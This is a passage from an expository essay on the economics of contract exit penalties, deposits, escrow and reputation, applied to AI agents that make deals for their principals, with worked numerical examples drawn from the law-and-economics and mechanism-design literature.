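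This stops working if both sides must have the same penalty, as in the model of An and Lesser. In the example, maximizing the total gain then requires a price of 44.4 and a penalty of 11.1, which gives the buyer 11.1 and the supplier only 2.4. A supplier with any bargaining power will ask for a different contract, even if it reduces the total. An and Lesser note that selfish parties may agree on a contract that doesn't maximize the total.

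The rules are no longer equivalent when a party is risk-averse, because payments fall due in different circumstances under each rule. A buyer short of cash may not regard a possible bill of 16.7 as equivalent to one of 3.5.

For less convenient distributions of outside offers, Sandholm and colleagues compute the contract numerically. Their method finds the thresholds and expected payoffs for a given price and pair of penalties, then varies the price and penalties to find the highest total expected payoff. Sandholm's eMediator service can also divide the gain equally or in another way that leaves both parties better off. The calculation requires users to estimate their outside offers, which is probably the hard part.

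### Spending money on a deal that may end

So far, we have assumed that neither party can change the loss from an exit. But a buyer that expects a delivery will often spend money preparing for it, which increases its loss if the goods don't come.

Suppose the machine shop has a 50% chance of getting the $15,000 offer and otherwise gets none. The buyer can spend $600 adapting its factory, which makes the parts worth $13,000 instead of $12,000 if they arrive and is useless if they don't. The adaptation adds $500 in value on average, which is less than it costs. But if a court will compensate the buyer for whatever it loses, the buyer gets the extra $1,000 whether or not the shop delivers, so it gains $400 by adapting. The compensation the shop can expect to pay rises by $500, which leaves the two of them $100 worse off in total.

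According to *Dynamic Contract Breach* (Zhang, 2008), Shavell (1980) and Rogerson (1984) both found that the damages courts normally award generally lead to too much investment, which economists call over-reliance. Shavell studied parties who cannot renegotiate their contract, and Rogerson studied parties who can.

The solution is to compensate the victim for the profit it would have made if it had invested the right amount, regardless of what it actually spent. Zhang calls this "efficient expectation damages". A decommitment penalty can do this easily because the parties fix it beforehand. If the penalty stays at $2,000, a buyer that spent $600 would risk wasting it and would average $1,900 instead of $2,000, so the buyer doesn't spend the money. If the chance of delivery were 80%, the spending would be worthwhile, and the right penalty would be $3,000.

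The right penalty may also change between signing and delivery. In Zhang's model, a seller invests in two stages, and the buyer can leave after either. The seller can save the cost of the second stage, and perhaps find another customer, only if the buyer leaves after the first.

Suppose a hotel charges $200 for a room. Serving a guest costs $60, or $40 if the hotel first spends $10 on preparation. A guest who cancels after the preparation costs the hotel $160, so the late fee should be $160. The early fee should be $150, because the hotel saves the $10, minus the expected profit from a replacement guest, which is $140 times the chance of finding one. If that chance is 25%, the early fee is $115, and if it is 75%, the early fee is $45. The gap between the early and late fees is wider in high season, when replacements are easier to find, and Zhang offers this as an explanation for what some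 hotels do.

The hotel also has to look for a replacement guest. Zhang finds that the hotel will usually search too little, because it ignores what the new guest gains from getting a room. It searches the right amount only if it can charge the new guest the full amount the room is worth to them.

A different problem arises when one party's spending benefits the other. Suppose the shop could spend $600 studying the buyer's machines and make parts worth $1,000 more to the buyer. At a fixed price, the shop gets nothing for this. Expectation damages would make it worse off, because better parts increase the buyer's loss if the shop leaves, and the shop has to cover that loss. Zhang reports that Che and Chung (1999) showed that the ranking of the damage rules changes for investments of this kind. A fixed penalty doesn't reward the shop for the investment, but the shop doesn't owe more for having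 made it.

### If the parties can renegotiate

Parties who picked a bad penalty can still renegotiate. Suppose the shop's penalty is only $500 and a stranger offers $11,000. Leaving would bring the shop $500 more than staying and cost the buyer $1,500, so the buyer can pay the shop $1,000 to stay. If the penalty is $6,000 and the offer is $15,000, the buyer can accept $3,500 instead to release the shop. Both parties benefit from renegotiating in each case, and the shop leaves only in the second, where its gain before any payment to the buyer exceeds the buyer's loss.

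This is an application of the Coase theorem, which holds that well-informed parties who can bargain at no cost will reach the efficient result whatever rights they start with. Under these conditions, the penalty affects only who pays whom.

But the starting point still matters for decisions made before the bargaining. Suppose the shop is certain to be the best supplier, and the buyer can again spend $600 to make the parts worth $1,000 more. If the shop can leave for free, it can wait until the buyer has spent the money and then threaten to leave unless the buyer pays a higher price. If they split the $1,000, the buyer recovers only $500 of its $600. A buyer that expects this will not spend the money, although the pair would have gained $400. Economists call this hold-up. A penalty makes the shop's threat expensive to carry out, so a penalty that is too low can discourage useful preparation,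 just as open-ended damages encourage too much.

Zhang shows that the penalties that work without renegotiation also work with it, as long as outsiders have no bargaining power. If the penalties already lead the parties to exit when they should, the parties have nothing to renegotiate.

### Penalties that keep newcomers out

When outsiders have bargaining power, two parties may deliberately set a penalty too high so that they can take money from an outsider who has not yet arrived. Zhang names Aghion and Bolton (1987) as a notable study of this.

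In a simple example, a buyer will pay up to $100 for a part that its established supplier makes for $50. A newcomer may appear whose cost is anywhere between $0 and $100, and nobody else can observe that cost. Without a contract, a newcomer whose cost is below $50 wins the order by charging just under $50. If no such newcomer appears, the supplier has no effective rival and charges $100.

Now suppose the buyer and the supplier sign beforehand at a price of $75, and the buyer can leave by paying $50. The newcomer has to charge no more than $25 to win the order, because the buyer must also pay the $50 penalty. The supplier loses only $25 when the buyer leaves, so the penalty is twice its loss.

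| | No contract | Price $75, penalty $25 | Price $75, penalty $50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer wins if its cost is below | $50 | $50 | $25 |
| Buyer's average gain | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Supplier's average gain | $25.00 | $25.00 | $31.25 |
| Newcomer's average gain | $12.50 | $12.50 | $3.13 |
| All three | $62.50 | $62.50 | $59.38 |

The supplier gains $6.25 from the high penalty and could lower its price a little so that the buyer gains as well. Both gains come at the newcomer's expense. The high penalty also keeps out a newcomer that can make the part for $40, so the supplier makes it for $50 instead, which wastes $10.

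This is a serious exception to Sandholm and Lesser's advice that the parties should choose their own penalties. Both signers are well informed and neither expects to lose by signing, but the penalty is still too high. The advice is safer in markets where competition forces outsiders to sell at cost, because the outsiders then have no profit for the signers to extract. In other markets, someone has to check whether penalties exceed what the receiving party would lose if the other party backed out.

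### The objection to efficient breach

Many legal scholars reject the idea that breaking a contract can be right because it is profitable. In their view, a promise gives the other side a right to performance, and a party that sells to a higher bidder takes a gain that it should at least share. Some want courts to order delivery routinely, a remedy called specific performance. Others want the party that breaks the contract to hand over its profit from doing so.

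Markovits and Schwartz defend expectation damages but call the theory of efficient breach "vacuous". They argue that if parties can bargain freely, every remedy leads to the efficient result, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one remedy to another.

They also argue that the party left behind does get a share of the gain, through the contract price. In their example, a seller can make a product for 6, the first buyer values it at 10, and a second buyer later bids 12. Under specific performance, the contract price is 8. The first buyer would gain 2 from delivery, and it charges the seller 3 for permission to sell to the second buyer. Under expectation damages, leaving is cheaper for sellers, so competition brings the price down to 7. The first buyer receives 10 − 7 = 3 in damages. The first buyer and the seller each end up with 3 under either remedy.

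The example relies on sellers competing for the buyer and on the buyer understanding what it signs. An agent that compares contracts by price alone might pay 8 for a contract that the seller can leave for a small penalty, and its principal would lose the share of the gain that a lower price should have provided.

Markovits and Schwartz decide the question on the cost of bargaining, which is higher when the seller has to buy its way out. This argument is weaker for software agents that bargain at almost no cost. Markovits and Schwartz also accept that efficiency may require a payment above the victim's loss when there is a need to encourage investment.

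Markovits and Schwartz answer the moral objection by arguing that a commercial contract is really a promise either to deliver or to pay the buyer what it would have gained from delivery, so a seller that pays instead of delivering has kept its promise. Critics have long resisted this reading. Markovits and Schwartz themselves quote the jurist Frederick Pollock, who wrote in 1881 that a man who orders a coat from a tailor wants the coat, not insurance against going without it.

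Klass (2012), in *To Perform or Pay Damages*, asks for evidence that firms mean to allow a choice between performing and paying when they write a contract that mentions only delivery. He observes that firms know how to write that choice into a contract, and that in many industries they commonly do. Klass reports that Shiffrin (2012) has similar doubts about inferring what the parties mean from what would be rational for them. Markovits and Schwartz (2012), in *The Expectation Remedy Revisited*, replied that their claims still hold. Katz, in *Virtue Ethics and Efficient Breach*, also thinks the moral criticism of efficient breach is misplaced. Arnold, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Myth of Optimal Expectation Damages*, report that law and economics scholars have criticized expectation damages too.

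A leveled-commitment contract avoids much of this dispute because it states the choice openly. Klass points out that Markovits and Schwartz's model equally supports an arrangement in which a court could order performance but the contract lets each party buy its way out.

The objection is stronger when the principal did not know that the other side could cancel. Markovits and Schwartz limit their argument to commercial deals and assume that the parties understand their contracts. A person who asks an agent to book a wedding venue probably thinks the venue is secured, even if the contract lets the owner cancel for $200. Markovits and Schwartz also mention experiments in which people commonly wanted more than expectation damages for a breach, but consider them irrelevant to commercial contracts, partly because the participants were individuals, not firms. Many principals of AI agents are individuals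 too. Their agents should at least tell them that the other side can cancel and what they would receive if it did.

Klass also favors punishing a knowing refusal to pay, while treating an honest misunderstanding of the contract more leniently. He writes that "there is no point in pricing failure to pay the price." This applies directly to decommitment penalties, because a party that leaves and pays causes only the harm the penalty was meant to cover, while one that leaves and refuses to pay undermines the whole arrangement.

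### Who could know the right number

A designer who wants to set the penalty needs several facts, and no single party is likely to know them all.

| What the designer must know | Who is likely to know it |
| --- | --- |
| What each party would lose if the other left | That party, which may exaggerate |
| How good each party's outside offers may be | Each party for itself, and a marketplace with records of similar deals |
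| How much preparation is worthwhile, and when it happens | The party that prepares |
| The chance of finding a replacement at each date | A marketplace, or a seller with many customers |
| Whether a newcomer could earn a profit that the signers might take | A market operator or regulator |

The designer needs to know less if only one side can leave. In the example with a price of 45, the right penalty for the supplier depended only on what the buyer would pay elsewhere, not on how good the supplier's own offers might be. Letting both sides leave raises the joint payoff from 16.4 to 18.5, but the designer then needs to know both parties' prospects and predict how they will respond to each other. If only the buyer could leave, the best joint payoff would be 15.1, so a designer who allows one exit should give it to the supplier, whose outside offers vary more.

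Bargaining over the whole contract limits how far a party can exaggerate its loss, because a buyer that demands a high penalty has to pay a higher price or lose the deal. This works only if the supplier correctly estimates how often it will want to leave. A supplier that thinks it never will may accept almost any penalty.

One party's potential loss can also be hidden from the other. In one of Letia and Groza's examples, a producer has bought three inputs for a total of 26 and sold its output for 34. If the supplier of one input, priced at 12, drops out, the producer loses a profit of 8 that depends on all four contracts. Letia and Groza suggest that agents announce how much they stand to lose. For damages based on what the victim has invested, they would cap the amount at the contract price unless the victim had told the other side about its risk. This gives a party with an unusually large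 potential loss a reason to disclose it while the other side can still charge for the risk or decline the deal.

An and Lesser doubt that system designers can know enough about the agents to choose the best penalties. But small errors do little harm, so a marketplace that has recorded thousands of cancellations and replacement prices could probably suggest a reasonable default for ordinary deals. The parties could change it when they know their case is different. The operator would still need to consider how the penalty affects newcomers, because both signers may profit from one that is too high.

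## Theory: deposits against promises made without intent to perform

In the models so far, each party signs one contract and performs it unless something better turns up. An agent that can sign hundreds of contracts in a minute may instead sign to hold options, to block rivals, or even in the hope that the other side will cancel and owe it a penalty. Whether such insincere commitments are profitable depends on the size of the penalty for cancelling and on whether the agent actually has to pay it.

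### Signing with five shops to use one

Suppose a buyer needs one batch of parts but cannot tell in advance how well each shop's parts will suit its machines. Every shop charges the same price. A batch is equally likely to be worth any amount from $10,000 to $12,000 to the buyer, who learns its value from a sample a few days after signing. The buyer can sign with several shops, look at the samples and keep the best contract.

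| Contracts signed | Average value of the best batch | Gain from the last contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $11,000 | |
| 2 | $11,333 | $333 |
| 3 | $11,500 | $167 |
| 4 | $11,600 | $100 |
| 5 | $11,667 | $67 |
| 6 | $11,714 | $48 |

With a $50 penalty, the fifth contract is worth signing and the sixth is not, so the buyer signs with five shops and drops four. Compared with signing with only one shop, it gains $667 in value and pays $200 in penalties. If each dropped shop loses $300 because it turned other work away, the shops lose $1,200 and get $200 back, which leaves the buyer and the shops together $533 worse off.

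With a $300 penalty, the buyer signs with two shops, which is the best number for everyone combined. A penalty that covers the counterparty's loss therefore corrects both how many contracts the buyer signs and whether the buyer leaves them. With no penalty, the buyer can sign with every willing shop and leave any of them without paying.

The $300 loss may shrink, however, because shops that expect buyers to cancel most bookings will stop turning other work away and sell the same slot several times. The buyer can then no longer count on the slot, and both sides are signing contracts they may not perform.

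Blocking a rival is harder to deter. Suppose a firm would gain $5,000 if its rival could not get parts this month, and only three shops can make them. The firm can book all three, cancel on the last day and pay each shop $300, which covers the shop's loss. This costs the firm only $900. To make it unprofitable, each shop would have to charge more than $1,667, over five times its own loss, which would also stop many honest cancellations. Penalties that rise as the date approaches are a better compromise, because late cancellations are the ones that hurt the rival.

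### When the seller cancels

Sellers can also sign more contracts than they intend to keep. *Selling Banner Ads* (Babaioff, Hartline and Kleinberg, 2008) studies websites that sell advertising space up to a year ahead. Requests arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each without knowing what will come later. The seller can cancel an accepted request by paying the customer a fixed fraction of the bid.

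Suppose the fee is 20% and the seller has one slot. The obvious rule, switching whenever a new bid exceeds the old one by more than the fee, can cost the seller most of its final bid in fees. If the bids are $100, $121, $146.20 and so on, each is only a dollar more than the seller needs to cover the old bid and the fee. After ten switches the seller holds a bid of $645 and has paid $535 in fees, which leaves $110.

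The best rule is to wait for a bid about 69% higher than the current one. The seller then always ends up with a bid of at least 59% of the highest, and the fees take at most 29% of that bid. The seller therefore keeps at least 42% of what it could have earned with perfect foresight, and no rule without randomness can guarantee more. *Selling Ad Campaigns* (Babaioff, Hartline and Kleinberg, 2009) later showed that a randomized rule can guarantee more.

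A seller with some idea of future demand can do much better. In *Prophet Inequalities with Cancellation Costs*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2024) worked out the best guarantee for a seller that knows how likely each future bid is. The table compares it with the guarantee from the rule above, again as a share of what a seller with perfect foresight would earn.

| Cancellation fee, as a share of the bid | No knowledge of future bids | Known probabilities |
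| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 42% | 82% |
| 100% | 17% | 67% |
| 200% | 10% | 60% |
| No cancelling | 0% | 50% |

The right to cancel is still valuable to the seller even when the fee equals the whole bid. In the worst case at that fee, a bid of $100 is followed by one that is equally likely to be $200 or nothing. The seller then averages $100 whatever it does, compared with $150 if it could foresee the second bid.

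A seller with several kinds of slot may also put a customer in the wrong one. Ekbatani, Feng and Niazadeh (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations*, found that when there are many slots of each kind, this problem determines the worst case if the fee is below about 36% of the bid. Above that, the cost of cancelling determines it.

All these guarantees are for the seller. A booking that ends as soon as someone bids 69% more is much weaker than an ordinary one, and a 20% fee covers the dropped customer's loss only if that loss is no more than 20% of its bid. An agent that reserves advertising space for a product launch should find out whether the booking can be cancelled this way before buying it.

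### Bidding in order to be dropped

A cancellation fee also attracts people who make contracts hoping to be cancelled and collect the fee. Constantin, Feldman and colleagues studied such speculators in a similar market in *Online Ad Slotting With Cancellations* (2008). Their scheme pays a dropped customer a fixed share of its bid, and a new bid must exceed the old one by a fixed percentage to displace it.

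If a displaced bidder receives 25% of its bid and each new bid must be double the old one, a speculator can profit from a slot it has no use for. Knowing that an advertiser will soon bid $1,600, the speculator bids about $100, $200, $400 and $800 under four names. Each bid displaces the one before, and the advertiser displaces the last, so the speculator collects about $375. The advertiser pays about $1,600, the slot's full value to it, when it would have paid nothing as the only bidder. The seller keeps about $1,225 and has little reason to object.

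The speculator takes a risk. If the advertiser had bid only $1,500, the speculator would have had to buy the slot for $800 and would have lost about $625 overall.

Constantin and colleagues prove that speculators together can take at most the value of the best possible allocation, multiplied by the fee rate and divided by the required improvement. In the example, that limit is $1,600 × 0.25 ÷ 1, or $400. If a new bid had to be triple the old one, the limit would be $200, but the seller would turn away more good bids. They also show that under the doubling rule, the winning advertisers' total value is at least a third of the best possible if the advertisers bid in their own interest and the speculators do not lose money overall.

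The fee is meant to compensate advertisers for the cost of preparing a campaign, but a speculator prepares nothing and keeps the fee as profit. Any rule that sets the penalty at the victim's expected loss has this problem, because some of the people who collect the penalty will have lost nothing. A market could pay less to customers who cannot show that they prepared, but someone would then have to check their evidence.

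### Letting buyers choose their own refund

If a seller cannot tell which buyers intend to keep their contracts, it can offer several contracts and let buyers choose. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) describes an airline that spends $100 to fill a seat. A third of its potential customers are leisure travelers, who value a flight at $100 to $200. The rest are business travelers, who are equally likely to value it at $200 to $300, if their trip turns out to matter, or at $0 to $100, if it does not. Travelers learn their exact values only later.

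If the airline waits until travelers know what the flight is worth to them, its best single price is $200, which earns an average of $33 per potential customer. It can earn $67 by selling two kinds of ticket in advance, a nonrefundable one for $150 and one for $175 that refunds $100 if the traveler cancels. Leisure travelers always want to fly, so they buy the cheaper ticket. Business travelers buy the refundable one, and half of them cancel and forfeit $75.

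The refund equals the cost the airline saves when a seat is empty, so travelers cancel exactly when flying is worth less to them than it costs the airline. This makes the total gain as large as possible, but the airline takes all of it. With the single price of $200, the total gain would fall to $50, but travelers would keep $17 of it.

Menus of this kind also make agents pay for promises they don't intend to keep. An agent that books ten seats intending to use only one will want refundable tickets, and will pay $75 for each of the nine it returns. An agent that is sure of its plans can save money by giving up the right to cancel, an option it would not have if everyone faced the same penalty.

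The menu sorts buyers only if they cannot withdraw from their contracts without loss. EU law lets consumers cancel many online purchases for a limited time. *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2015) shows that if every buyer can withdraw without loss after learning what the purchase is worth to them, then under fairly general conditions the seller does best with an ordinary sales contract that does not sort buyers beforehand. In the airline example, a leisure traveler who turned out to value the flight at $120 would return the $150 ticket. A free right to withdraw protects a principal whose agent bought the wrong thing, but it also restores the free option to cancel.

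### How large a deposit has to be

All these calculations assume that a party will pay if it leaves. A deposit makes payment more certain because the money has already changed hands. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 24 games for testing how language models treat one another, includes a game about deposits. Two players each post a deposit, *d*, and then decide whether to perform or breach. A player that breaches alone loses its deposit to the other. The table shows a player's payoffs.

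| | Other player performs | Other player breaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player performs | 3 | *d* |
| Player breaches | 5 − *d* | 1 |

Without deposits, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players breach and get 1 each.

If the other player performs, performing is better when 3 is more than 5 − *d*, that is, when the deposit *d* is above 2. If the other player breaches, performing is better when *d* is above 1. Breaching therefore remains the better choice with a deposit below 1, while a deposit above 2 makes performing better whatever the other player does.

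When the deposit *d* is between 1 and 2, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In equilibrium, one can breach while the other performs and takes the breaching player's deposit as compensation. If neither knows which role it will have, there is also an equilibrium in which each performs with probability *d* − 1. With a deposit of 1.5, each then performs half the time and receives an average payoff of 2.25.

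The benchmark sets the deposit at 2. A player that expects the other to perform then gets 3 whether it performs or breaches, although breaching would reduce the other's payoff from 3 to 2. Because the model had nothing to gain or lose, an observer can learn little from a single breach at this deposit about whether deposits deter it. The game is repeated, so a player may perform for fear of retaliation, but deposits of 1.5 and 2.5 would be a clearer test.

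The threshold is 2 because, without a deposit, a party that breaches alone gets 5 instead of 3. The victim loses 3, so only a deposit of 3 would fully compensate it. In this game, any deposit that fully compensates the victim also deters breach, because a lone breach always lowers the combined payoff. When leaving would raise the combined payoff, a party that has posted a deposit equal to the victim's loss leaves and forfeits it, so the deposit works like a decommitment penalty paid in advance.

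If the contract destroyed forfeited deposits instead of giving them to the victim, a breach would still cost the breacher *d*, so the thresholds would stay at 1 and 2. The victim would get nothing, but nobody could profit from falsely claiming a breach. The thresholds rise if some breaches can't be proved. If the victim can prove only half of them, the deposit has to exceed 4 to deter a player that expects the other to perform.

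### Deposits on sealed bids

A bidder, like a party to a contract, can make a promise without intending to keep it. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, consider an auction in which bidders send encrypted bids and reveal them only after all the bids are in. The seller can submit bids under false names, wait for the real bids to be revealed, and then reveal only the fake ones that help it.

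Suppose there is one real buyer, who is equally likely to value the item at $100 or $200. An honest seller sets a minimum price of $100 and earns $100. A dishonest seller adds a fake sealed bid of $200. If the buyer bids $200, the seller opens the fake bid and charges $200. If the buyer bids $100, the seller leaves the fake bid sealed and charges $100. The dishonest seller therefore earns $150 on average.

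In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, anyone who leaves a bid sealed pays a fine to the winner. With a fine of $100, the dishonest seller earns $200 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average is $100, so the seller gains nothing from the fake bid.

They prove that a fine equal to the seller's best minimum price is enough if very high values become rare quickly, as they do in an exponential distribution. But for some distributions no fine is large enough. Suppose the chance that the buyer values the item above $*x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1. Every price then earns $1 on average. For example, a price of $1,000 sells once in a thousand auctions. A seller that plants ten fake bids at widely spaced high prices can earn nearly $10 on average, because the buyer pays the highest fake bid below its own. The seller owes fines only when the buyer's value is above the lowest fake bid, and the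 seller can set that bid so high that this almost never happens.

In auctions and elsewhere, a fixed deposit does not deter an agent that can arrange to lose it rarely and gain a lot when it does. A larger deposit may not solve the problem if a principal gives its counterparty an option on something whose value is very uncertain.

*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends the scheme to sales of several items, where all messages go on a public ledger and every bid carries a deposit. Selling several items gives the seller new ways to cheat, such as announcing eleven items when it has ten and ensuring that a fake bid wins one. Ganesh and Zhang prove that if very high values are rare enough, the same deposit still deters cheating, and no smaller deposit would, even for a single item. Sales of several items need larger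 deposits if the seller can send each bidder private messages instead of using the ledger.

In these auctions, anyone can check whether a bid stayed sealed, so nobody has to judge the bidder's intentions. Nobody needs to know who is behind a bid either, since a bidder who uses false names has to post a deposit for each one.

### Penalties the other side cannot see

A principal or a regulator might fine the agent's operator for broken contracts. Such a penalty gives the agent a reason to perform, but the counterparty may not know about it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) examines whether hidden penalties lead to better terms.

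Li's main example is a borrower that can repay a loan with interest or default, in which case a court gives its assets to the lender. The assets work rather like a deposit. If the lender can see them, a borrower with $750,000 can credibly offer 50% interest, raise $500,000 and gain $250,000 from the deal. A borrower with $240,000 can credibly offer only 20%, so it raises $200,000 and gains $160,000. (These figures take one unit in the model as $1 million.)

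If the lender knows only that the borrower has one of these two amounts, both types gain $160,000. A richer borrower cannot prove that it is richer by offering 50%, because a poorer one could make the same offer and default.

The two types might still offer the same high rate, with only the richer one repaying. The lender would then lend cautiously, because it might be dealing with the poorer one. The richer borrower could do better by offering a slightly lower rate for a slightly smaller loan. A borrower that planned to default would not want this deal, because it would get less money and gain nothing from the lower rate. The lender should therefore conclude that whoever makes the new offer will repay, so the original arrangement cannot last. Only contracts that the poorest borrower would keep remain.

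The result depends on lenders interpreting unexpected offers this way, a standard assumption in such models. The result also holds when the penalty compensates nobody. A government agency that refuses to pay a supplier may face a legal penalty, but if suppliers cannot see how severe it is, they offer every agency the terms they would offer the one with the mildest penalty.

For an AI agent, this is a strong reason to prefer a visible deposit to a private fine. An operator that would lose $10,000 if its agent broke a contract gets no better terms than one that would lose $100, unless it can show that it has more at stake. A marketplace could certify how much each agent has at stake, but if it sorted agents into bands, each would get the terms that suit the agent with the least at stake in its band. Li's model covers a single deal, and an agent with a known record may not need to show as large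 a stake.

### Escrow with deposits on both sides

In a sale between strangers, the seller may fail to deliver or the buyer may fail to pay. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes a blockchain contract that holds deposits from both. The seller posts a deposit and a digital fingerprint of the file for sale. The buyer pays the price into the contract and adds a deposit. The seller then sends the file, and the buyer compares it with the fingerprint.

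If the buyer confirms, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If the buyer complains, the program checks the file and takes the deposit of whichever side lied. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari reason backwards from the last step to show that each side does best by being honest, however small the deposits are.

This works only if the program can check the file, and a program cannot check whether a book has arrived. For physical goods, *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow contract that relies on the buyer to confirm delivery. For an item priced at $100, the buyer and seller each deposit $200. When the buyer confirms, the buyer gets $100 back and the seller gets $300.

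A buyer that receives the item but never confirms loses $100, and the seller loses $300. A purely selfish buyer has no reason to do this, but a spiteful one can accept the loss to make the seller lose three times as much. A buyer that can make a believable threat not to confirm might also demand $150 for confirming, and the seller would lose less by paying. Increasing the seller's deposit protects an honest buyer better, but it also lets a dishonest one threaten a larger loss. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis does not cover parties who will lose money to hurt the other side.

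### Who decides that someone has breached

A sufficiently accurate arbiter can limit such losses. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, adds one to a simple escrow contract. A buyer that says the goods never arrived must bet a fixed sum that the arbiter will agree. The seller can give up, or match the bet and contest the claim. The winner gets the price and its own bet back, and the loser gets nothing.

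The bet must be large enough to stop a dishonest seller from contesting a true complaint, but small enough that an honest seller will contest a false one. Suppose the price is $100 and the arbiter is wrong 30% of the time. A dishonest seller that contests has a 30% chance of winning $100 and a 70% chance of losing its bet, so the bet must be above $43 to stop it. An honest seller has a 70% chance of winning $100 and a 30% chance of losing its bet, so it will contest only if the bet is below $233.

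| How often the arbiter is wrong | Bets that work for a $100 item |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $11 to $900 |
| 30% | $43 to $233 |
| 45% | $82 to $122 |
| 50% or more | none |

A bet equal to the price works whenever the arbiter is right more than half the time, but the incentive to be honest shrinks as the arbiter makes more mistakes. With a $100 bet, Schwartzbach proves that any dishonest choice costs at least $80 on average if the arbiter is wrong 10% of the time, but only $10 if it is wrong 45% of the time.

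Because the bet has upper limits, a larger stake can make a contract less safe. An honest seller facing a $300 bet and a 30% error rate would let a false complaint succeed, and a seller without the cash would have to let it succeed even at a much lower bet. Error rates may also depend on who is arguing. An agent good at producing convincing evidence could cause an arbiter to err in its favor more often, and the parties have to choose the bet before they know whether this will happen.

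### What deposits cost

If a firm can borrow at 8% a year, tying up $2,000 in a deposit for 30 days costs it about $13. If a breach wastes as much as the deposit, a deposit of any size is worth having when it prevents a breach in more than about 0.7% of contracts. This threshold doubles if both sides post deposits, and it rises to 8% for a one-year contract with a single deposit. Deposits therefore suit short contracts with strangers better than long contracts with firms that are easy to take to court.

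The cost falls most heavily on poorer principals. A small firm that borrows at 30% pays about $49 for the same deposit, and with only $10,000 to spare, it can have at most five such contracts open at once. This limit helps restrain an agent that would sign with fifty shops and keep one contract, but it applies equally to an honest firm with six customers. A rich firm that wants to block a rival can still afford to lose its deposits. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari note that larger deposits may discourage malicious parties but also make it harder to trade.

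*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a cap on the total penalties across an agent's open contracts, which requires no cash up front. The cap is higher for agents that do better in tests of how reliably they follow instructions and resist manipulation. It limits what a principal could owe if its agent broke all of its contracts. It does much less to prevent insincere signing, because a contract with a small penalty uses little of the cap. Under a cap of $10,000, an agent could have five contracts open with penalties of $2,000 each, or two hundred with penalties of $50 each.

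## Theory: reputation as a penalty when identities can be replaced

Reputation can hold an agent to its contracts without tying up cash. The agent performs as long as its one-time gain from a breach is smaller than the present value of the profit it would lose from customers going elsewhere.

### How much the loss of future business deters

Suppose an agent earns $10 a period and has a discount factor of 0.95, which means that it values a dollar next period at 95 cents today. If customers would shut it out forever after a breach, the breach would cost it

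10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95/0.05 = $190.

A breach that brings in less than $190 is then not worth it. But if the agent can return under a new name and regain its full trade after five periods, it loses only

10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵) ≈ $43.

Any breach worth more than $43 to the agent is now profitable, and the agent can breach again each time it has rebuilt its business. The deterrent is even weaker if customers do not always find out about breaches.

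| Periods without trade after a breach | Largest breach deterred if customers always find out | If they find out half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $9.50 | $4.75 |
| 5 | $43 | $21 |
| 20 | $122 | $61 |
| All later periods | $190 | $95 |

Reputation can help enforce a decommitment penalty. An agent that would lose $190 of future profit by refusing to pay a $150 penalty will pay it without a court order. But reputation can also deter exits that ought to happen. The machine shop in the earlier example owes its buyer $2,000 if it leaves. If other customers treat a paid exit as a broken promise, and the shop loses another $1,500 of business, it will turn down outside offers between $12,000 and $13,500 that would have made the shop and its buyer jointly better off. A useful record therefore distinguishes a party that left and paid from one that left without paying.

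### Honest newcomers pay for cheap names

A "phoenix company" closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent could do much the same by copying itself and taking new credentials. Customers cannot tell such an agent from a real newcomer, so they have reason to distrust both. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) works out the losses this distrust causes.

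In this model, each player meets a random partner every period. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. A fixed share of players leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

If names are permanent, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. When a player cheats, everyone cheats that player in the next period, so the cheater gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next period if still there. If players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The other players then have to make being new a disadvantage. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them.

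If 10% of players leave each period, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods. This wastes about 5% of what full cooperation would produce, or roughly half a point per player over an average stay of ten periods. The players could avoid the waste by agreeing that all cooperation will end if anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than dues.

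Real markets have similar customs. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's check to clear before shipping, and people who traded playing cards online expected anyone without a trading record to send their card first. A new AI agent might likewise have to pay in advance. Friedman and Resnick also find that dues waste less than letting newcomers start with small deals, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose in dues.

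An entry fee could replace dues, but a fee large enough to deter rich players from cheating may keep poor ones out. Suppose money matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. With 10% turnover, a fee that deters the rich player costs the poor player the equivalent of about 111 points, while the poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once per market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies one name, using encryption that prevents even the intermediary from learning which name it certified. Certificates are optional, but players distrust names without one, so honest players have a reason to get one. This restores nearly full cooperation without dues or fees. The certificate could cover one kind of auction or every auction site. Broader coverage makes a bad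 record follow people to more places, but it also carries over information they may want to keep separate.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

An agent with a better reputation has more business to lose, but it may also control more of other people's money. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can steal some of that money and start again.

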